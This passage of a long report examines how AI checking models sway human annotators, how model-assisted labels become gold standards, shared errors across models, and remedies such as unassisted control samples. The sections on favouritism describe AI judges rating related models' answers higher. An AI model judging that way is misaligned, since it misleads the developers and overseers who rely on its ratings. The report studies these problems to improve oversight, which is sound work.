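Paying raters more for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the model had got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the model's full output still did far worse than that. This suggests that many of them had read the model's argument and found it convincing, and weren't simply being lazy.

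Every form of help made raters slower, and they took longest when given only search results. Quotations also added considerably to the time per sentence, perhaps because raters opened and read the linked pages.

### The gain that practice overtook

The study's best result, 91.3%, came from using the model where it was confident and raters who had quotations for the rest. In that run, the raters' majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, about 67 more sentences than the model alone got right.

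The quotations probably account for only part of the two-point gain over the earlier 89.3%, which came from the first round, when the task was new. The later run was open to everyone who had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to its high accuracy.

Another round, with experienced raters in every group, gives a fairer comparison. Single unaided raters were now right on 82.7% of the whole test set, up from 75.1%. (Some of this may be because better raters were more likely to come back.) With the doubtful sentences going to a majority of raters, the totals were:

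| Who judged the doubtful sentences | Total accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Raters with all of that and the confidence score | 88.9% |

The quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output with its confidence score had made no significant difference overall in the previous round, but now it lowered single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Raters who are more accurate on their own lose more accuracy when they defer.

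Annotators on a long contract are more like this experienced group than the first group. A checking model that helps in a two-week pilot could be useless or damaging by the third month, and a company would notice only if it kept some annotators working without the model.

Dividing the work between people and the model was more successful, since all four human groups beat the model alone. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and today's models would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

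### A wider test in 2026

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, later directed a test of whether the approach works beyond fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets, including questions on graduate-level science, long stories, factual searches and detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the questions, and so did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

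Xu and colleagues left out one dataset on which the model was almost perfect and used part of the remaining data to set the thresholds. On the other 952 questions, the model scored 68.9% and the majority vote of the human raters scored 49.9%. The best way of splitting the questions between them scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from zero.

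The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could not have raised total accuracy much above 78%. The actual routing achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

It failed because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues mainly used the model's stated confidence, adjusted to match its past accuracy. They also tried a measure based on agreement between repeated answers, much like DeepMind's. On the deception questions, no measure of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. That is unfortunate because people's errors differed most from the model's on some of these questions. In one dataset, people noticed social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats.

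The two studies conflict less than their overall results suggest. Of the datasets, FACTS Search is the closest to DeepMind's task because it consists of factual questions that people can look up. Routing raised accuracy on it from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6 points that Jain and colleagues gained with unaided raters. That is only three questions out of 180, but it is consistent with routing working for some kinds of task and not others. The raters' expertise also matters, since people without scientific training were unlikely to correct a model's mistakes on graduate-level physics. Xu and colleagues accept that experts might have produced a different result.

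The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. Individual participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's first choice was right. The 5.3-point gain on the remaining questions was not statistically significant.

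Xu and colleagues overstate this result when they call it over-reliance, because these participants, unlike DeepMind's raters, did not lose accuracy when the model was wrong. They did fail to improve where improvement mattered most. The second suggestion was meant to help in those cases, but people tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

Another method had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass the doubtful ones to people. It helped with factual searches and long stories but got none of the deception questions right. In one case, an AI might have been acting suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, but the model produced only small questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the AI's behaviour. Across all 122 questions, single answers given with this method were slightly less accurate than unaided ones (26.3%),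 despite the paper's statement that the method improved them.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

DeepMind's raters had just over two minutes per sentence, and might have caught more of the model's mistakes with more time. However, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that more time alone may not be enough. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias can trigger it by leading raters to believe the model's answer, which they then favour information to support.

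In the first of two studies, 192 people answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

Talking with the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying its answer every time. Half the participants had also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. That half scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, and only the 69% was significantly below the model's accuracy. The arguments helped on the questions the model had got wrong, though this comparison was not part of the original plan.

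The second study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 a question and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of things to look up that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For a Lojban translation, one item was the exact meaning of the word "klaku".

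The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants who each spent many hours on research did no better than if they had copied GPT-4. The list was part of the problem, since experts thought only about half of even its high-priority items would help a layperson.

More worryingly, when GPT-4 got a question wrong, participants were on average more confident in its answer after their research than before. This was true even of participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people found support for some of the claims in GPT-4's explanation and took it as support for the conclusion. For example, a wrong legal answer can cite three real rules and misapply one of them, and someone who looks up only the other two will be reassured.

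Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Two others scored 58.3% and 50%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but you would expect this spread if seeing GPT-4's answers moved both weak and strong researchers closer to GPT-4's score.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version, describes the first study as preliminary and limits the negative results to the simple methods tested. It also re-examines an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, the longest conversations tended to end in wrong answers, though hard questions may also just take longer to discuss. The participants may have succeeded by answering what they knew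 and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it helps less as models improve.

### Remedies and how well they work

DeepMind's raters deferred to the checking model despite repeated warnings. Telling people about the problem is the simplest remedy, and European law relies on it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee an AI system "to remain aware" of automation bias.

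A second approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the model's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews tests of this and similar techniques, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In one-off decisions, these techniques reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but three of them failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective versions frustrating, which matters for annotators who have to use them all day.

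Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies still deferred to the model even though they made their own judgements before seeing its output. Those first judgements were quick guesses, only slightly better than chance in the first study, and someone with little basis for an opinion has little reason to keep it when the model's answer differs. Judging first would probably work better if annotators had to do their own research before answering. Their unaided judgements could also be compared with their final ones, as in the ICLR trial.

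Hiding the verdict has the most direct support, which comes from DeepMind's experiment with quotations. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites a related experiment on question answering, in which people over-relied less on answers that listed their sources. *AI Watchdog* reviews five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. This partly explains why the form of help matters, since a quotation with a link is easy to check against its source, while a paragraph of reasoning may take as much work to check as the problem takes to solve.

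This remedy suits fact-checking better than some other annotation work. A critic that found a bug could show the annotator a test input and the program's output, and let them draw the conclusion. It is harder to think of neutral evidence that an essay has the wrong tone. Selected quotations can also mislead by omission, which is a reason to include the full search results, as DeepMind did.

The choice of annotators has some effect too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people review labels that a model had already filled in. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of the model's mistakes uncorrected. Sceptics changed more correct labels but were more accurate overall. Fewer than half the annotators answered the questions about their attitudes, so the link between attitudes and performance is tentative. Requiring people to supply a correction raised accuracy only from 66% to 68%.

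Routing by confidence avoids the problem for most items by leaving them to the model. It works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong and people are better than the model on the remaining items. DeepMind's task met both conditions, but most of the tasks in the 2026 study did not. A company can check whether its own task meets them by having experts label a few hundred items across the range of model confidence.

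Routing also does not correct the mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Of the model's roughly 236 errors on DeepMind's sentences, about 125 were on the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed. Even in the best run, these made up three-quarters of the remaining errors. Sending those sentences to the same raters would have added errors, because the raters' majority verdict in the first round was wrong on about 18% of them, while the model was wrong on only 8%. Finding the model's confident mistakes would take trained fact-checkers like those who set the gold labels, and they are so expensive that they could probably check only a sample.

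## When model-assisted labels become the standard of correctness

Trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, so the DeepMind researchers could tell when raters had deferred to a wrong verdict. Most projects have no better set of labels to compare against. Their annotators' labels are the gold labels, and if a model helped produce them, its mistakes can become part of the standard that developers use to train and score models.

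### An experiment with suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much a model's suggestions change human labels, using 410 annotators recruited through Prolific. The main material was 200 quotations from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions. Community workers had written 20 labels for the themes, such as "Family & Friends" under external motivations and "Mistrust or Skepticism" under vaccine hesitancy. A quotation could have several labels or none. Five annotators labelled each quotation, and a label counted as gold if at least three of them applied it.

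The control group saw only the quotation. Three other groups also saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen. One group saw them as a line of "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and with 200 quotations from conversations in Boston.

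The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without help, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference.

Annotators who saw suggestions for the New York quotations felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. They did not do significantly better or worse on test questions that almost everyone in a pilot group had answered the same way. Those questions were easy, so they could reveal only a serious misunderstanding.

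GPT-4's suggestions changed which labels annotators chose. A majority of annotators applied 81% to 87% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen when they saw its suggestions, depending on the format, compared with 40% when they did not. Annotators accepted the suggestions despite the note about AI.

The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators applied also rose, from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A project manager would normally take higher agreement as a sign of good work, but here agreement rose because all five people had seen the same suggestions.

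These changes could alter a study's conclusions. The control group labeled only four quotations as mentioning "Basing decisions on data" as a reason for a vaccine decision, making it the rarest of three personal motives. With GPT-4's suggestions, the count was 19, level with "Getting back to normal".

### What happened to the models' scores

Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the human labels, first the unassisted ones and then the ones made with that model's text suggestions:

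| Labels treated as correct | GPT-4's average F1 | Llama's average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted annotators | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Annotators who saw the model's own suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both rows, and only the standard used to score them differed. On the label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A developer who had skipped the control group would have reported an average F1 of 0.79 and could truthfully have said that people had reviewed every label.

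Part of the rise may reflect better labels. Annotators had 20 labels to consider for each quotation, and a suggestion may have reminded them of one they had overlooked. Duolingo's annotators had also left out tags that belonged. The unassisted labels were not a firm standard, since agreement in the pilot was low to medium. To tell how much of the rise came from better labels and how much from deference to the suggestions, experts would have to judge the disputed labels without knowing which group had chosen them.

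When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as correct, Llama's F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against labels from unassisted people. This is one sign that the models' labels reflect an interpretation of the task that differs from people's. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that crowd workers may be easier to influence than experts or people who know the community.

### Three ways the process can become circular

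In the suggested-label experiment, a model is scored against labels it influenced. Nahum and colleagues' corrected test set has a milder version of this problem, because the experts never checked the labels that the models agreed with. Benchmarks can have it too. In RewardBench 2, some of the gold labels come from models, including GPT-4o and Claude. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges from those same families, and it used the original RewardBench to avoid the model-produced labels.

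A gold standard written by a model also distorts comparisons between other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model as the judge and marked the others against its answers. This overrated models weaker than the judge, by accepting wrong answers that the judge also gave, and underrated stronger models, by rejecting correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. A developer who relied on such a standard could miss progress beyond the judge's level.

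Circularity can also arise when the checking model shares errors with the model whose answers people are rating. Suppose a chatbot recommends an outdated dose of a medicine, and the checking model learned the same dose from the same web pages. The checking model doesn't flag the answer, and an annotator who takes the lack of a flag as approval rates it highly. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model. OpenAI's Codex reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people.

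A checking model may be trained on data that an earlier checking model filtered. For example, the earlier model might confidently get 100 items of one kind wrong, while annotators label 80 of them correctly and make the model's mistake on the other 20. If the developer removes every item where the model disagrees with the label, only the 20 wrong labels remain. The next checking model is then trained only on wrong labels for that kind of item.

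An earlier checker can also help train its successor. OpenAI asked contractors to keep bugs that an existing critic had missed at least once, and it replaced that critic twice while collecting the data. This concentrated the training data on the earlier critics' weak points, whereas the filter in the example hides those weak points.

### An example with shared errors

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 labels contains 100 wrong ones. Of these, 30 are shared errors, which the checking model tends to make too, and 70 are unrelated slips. The model catches 90% of the slips (63) and 10% of the shared errors (3), and someone corrects all 66. That leaves 34 errors, of which 27 are shared. The dataset now has far fewer errors, but shared errors make up 79% of them instead of 30%.

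If the labels are comparisons between answers, and every shared error favours the longer answer while the slips favour long and short answers equally, the slips roughly cancel out. The bias towards long answers is then 30 labels before checking and 27 afterwards. Checking has reduced the number of errors by two-thirds but the bias by only a tenth. Since both have fallen, failing to catch shared errors does not by itself make a dataset more biased than it was.

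False flags can do that. Suppose the model also flags 5% of the 900 correct labels, always because it prefers the longer answer, and annotators accept a third of these 45 flags:

| | Before checking | After checking | After checking, with 15 false flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated slips | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| Errors favouring long answers | 30 | 27 | 42 |
| All errors | 100 | 34 | 49 |

The dataset now has half as many errors as it started with, but a stronger bias. An overall error rate would show only the improvement. This is why over-reliance matters more when the accepted mistakes are all in the same direction.

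### Why consistent errors do more damage to a reward model

A reward model learns the gap between two answers' scores from how often people prefer one to the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, A's score minus B's is ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, which gives A a lead of 2.2. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowers A's share of recorded wins to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and its lead to 1.5, but the reward model still ranks A above B. This is consistent with Wu's finding that corrupted labels halved the strength of the reward signal but had little effect on accuracy.

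Now suppose a checking model flags answers like A because they cite no source, and annotators defer to it so often that A wins only 40% of the time. The gap becomes −0.4. The reward model now ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and more data of the same kind will only make that ranking more certain.

A reward model also carries consistent errors over to new answers more easily than random errors. The lack of a source is visible in the text, so the model can learn to penalise it everywhere. A random slip has no such feature, so even if the model memorises that one comparison, it learns little that applies to others. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse because it searches for answers that score well, and adding a source, even an irrelevant one, is an easy way to raise the score.

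*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same reasoning to human raters whose judgements shift under stress, but it proposes a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

Real errors are seldom as random as the slips in the example. Pan and colleagues note that mistakes in preference data cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns. Human mistakes can therefore do lasting damage too. McAleese and colleagues worried about adding to them, warning that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance".

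### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and higher still between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

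*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Its similarity measure works like Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement calculated from the two models' accuracy. Similarity rose with capability across developers, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. Because better models make fewer mistakes overall, the number of shared mistakes can still fall while they make up a larger proportion of the total.

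Newer models also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the items that each decision model had got wrong most confidently. The language models' verdicts repeated one decision model's errors 96.0% of the time and the other's 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, each figure would have been about half.

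The "errors" here are disagreements with human labels, and some of those labels may be wrong. The human raters worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the models read new versions of the criteria, so a shared misreading of the criteria could explain some of the overlap. Such a misreading would still matter in annotation work, because clients want their guidelines applied as they meant them.

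### Favouring related models

Models tend to give higher ratings to models that make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

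This kind of bias can pass from one model to another through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the large models judge these copies against one another.

Their measure compares how two judges treat the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over both judges and their students. These were the results for GPT-4o and Gemini with different links between the judge and the training data:

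| Link between the judge and the student's training data | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a different series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose the better of two answers | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to model-assisted labelling, because the student learned from the judge's preferences rather than its writing. The bias was much weaker than when students imitated the judge's answers, but it was still there. In the second row, the bias was almost as strong after an extra generation. Of these results, that one is closest to training a checking model on an earlier one's data, although Li and colleagues passed on answers rather than filtered labels.

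The effect was not universal, since the score between GPT-4o and Llama was about zero. The effect also seems to depend heavily on style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but rewriting the answers to remove stylistic traits cut one score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### The case for a checker that shares some errors

Defenders of using models to check annotations can reply that human errors are correlated too. Annotators read the same guidelines, and many favour long answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that people under the same workload and supervision may drift in the same direction.

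Kohli's study allows a rough comparison between panels of models and panels of people. It converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on one dataset, equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. The people's errors were therefore far from independent, but less correlated than the models'.

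The comparison favors the humans because the gold label was the majority view of 100 people from the same crowd, so a misreading that most people share would count as correct. In forecasting, where actual events determine the correct answer, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

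The reply's better argument is that a checker only needs to add information, even if it isn't independent. In the worked example, the checking model missed nine in ten shared errors and still removed two-thirds of all errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured something similar in 15 models that judged whether claims were true. They mostly read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. When they paired two models, disagreement exposed around 40% of the more accurate one's mistakes about false claims. That helps a reviewer who would otherwise have found none of those mistakes, even though the other 60% stayed hidden.

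Kohli's panel did no better than its best member on most of the datasets, and Rao and Callison-Burch gained at most 2.7 percentage points by passing doubtful items from one model to another. But both studies combined models with other models. Combining a person with a model may help more, depending on how often they are wrong on the same items.

Outside evidence can also break the circularity, because some facts, such as whether a program crashes when someone runs it, don't depend on any model's opinion. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI annotators a web-search tool for checking facts and a code tool for testing programs and arithmetic. On pairs of long factual answers in which one answer contained planted errors, a GPT-4o annotator with a simple prompt picked the better answer 63% of the time without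 the tools and 81% with them. With a more detailed prompt, accuracy was 78% without the tools and 80% with them, so better instructions alone could have produced much of the first gain. Across all the tasks, the tools helped often but not always.

A model still has to interpret what the tools return. As Findeis and colleagues acknowledge, their system relies on the language model's judgement of the search results. Likewise, a model that misunderstands a coding task may write tests for the wrong behaviour, which a faulty program will pass. The check is more independent of the model when the client supplies the tests, or when the annotator opens the source and reads it.

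This reply is a convincing defence of using a checking model to find errors, but it does not justify treating the checked labels as the gold standard for evaluating that model or related models. Those models would also make most of the errors that remain.

### Keeping an unassisted control sample

The simplest safeguard is to have some annotators label a random sample without seeing model output. The control group in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment labelled only 200 quotations from each city, which was enough to reveal a rise of more than 0.3 in F1. Developers can use such a sample to score models and to see which labels become more common with assistance.

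Correcting a known bias can also help. Li and colleagues collected human judgements of pairs of answers in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They then measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model's answer than the other one. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a held-out set reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points, but telling GPT-4 to be fair did not help. Kim and colleagues similarly advise calibrating each pair of judge and judged model against known answers, because the error differs from pair to pair.

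A control sample can show that assisted and unassisted labels differ, but not which are correct. Unassisted annotators make mistakes, and some may secretly use a chatbot, in which case the sample is no longer a control. Experts should therefore settle at least some of the disagreements. The company also has to keep the sample out of later filtering, or the checking model will gradually change it too.

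### Choosing a checker from another family

Using a different company's model seems an obvious way to avoid shared errors. It helps less than one might expect. The share of false claims that two models both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, that change would cut the share they both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% would cut it to 6.8%.

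The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller. Same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring the overlap between two particular models makes more sense than relying on their brand names. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair.

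Adding more models also has a limit. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and noted that no method of choosing among their answers can succeed on a question they all get wrong. It found almost no such questions in multiple-choice tests, but some in open-ended mathematics and code. In one set of science questions, they appeared only when the models had to write their own answers.

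Choosing a checker from a different model family helps more against favouritism. Li and colleagues found that bias scores fell sharply as the judge became less closely related to the source of the training data, and much of that bias concerned style. A company whose annotators judge tone or overall quality therefore has good reason to avoid a checker related to the chatbot. For factual errors, a more accurate checker from the same family may be better.

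### Rechecking items that raised no flag

Someone also has to look at the labels the model passed. In the worked example, the model flags 111 of the 1,000 labels (66 correctly and 45 falsely), and the other 889 contain 34 errors. A reviewer who reads a random 100 of those 889 would find about four errors, of which three would probably be shared errors. This is too slow for cleaning the data, but it gives a rough estimate of how many errors the model misses.

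To choose these items more efficiently, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that both models had accepted, from most to least likely to be false. Between 31% and 48% of the claims in its top tenth were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly selected claims. The detector was much less reliable on datasets it had not trained on, and it needs access to the models' internal activity, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide. A stronger classifier trained only to recognise true claims did better than the detector.

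They also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A researcher asks both models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The check can't detect a consistent mistake, such as answering yes only to "larger", and it works only for claims that have a clear opposite.

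The reviewers need something the original annotators lacked, such as expertise, more time or a way to test the answer, because otherwise they may repeat the shared errors. They should also look for a pattern in the errors they find. If all three shared errors in a sample involve the same misunderstood guideline, a company can recheck every item in the dataset that the guideline covers, without reading the other unflagged labels.
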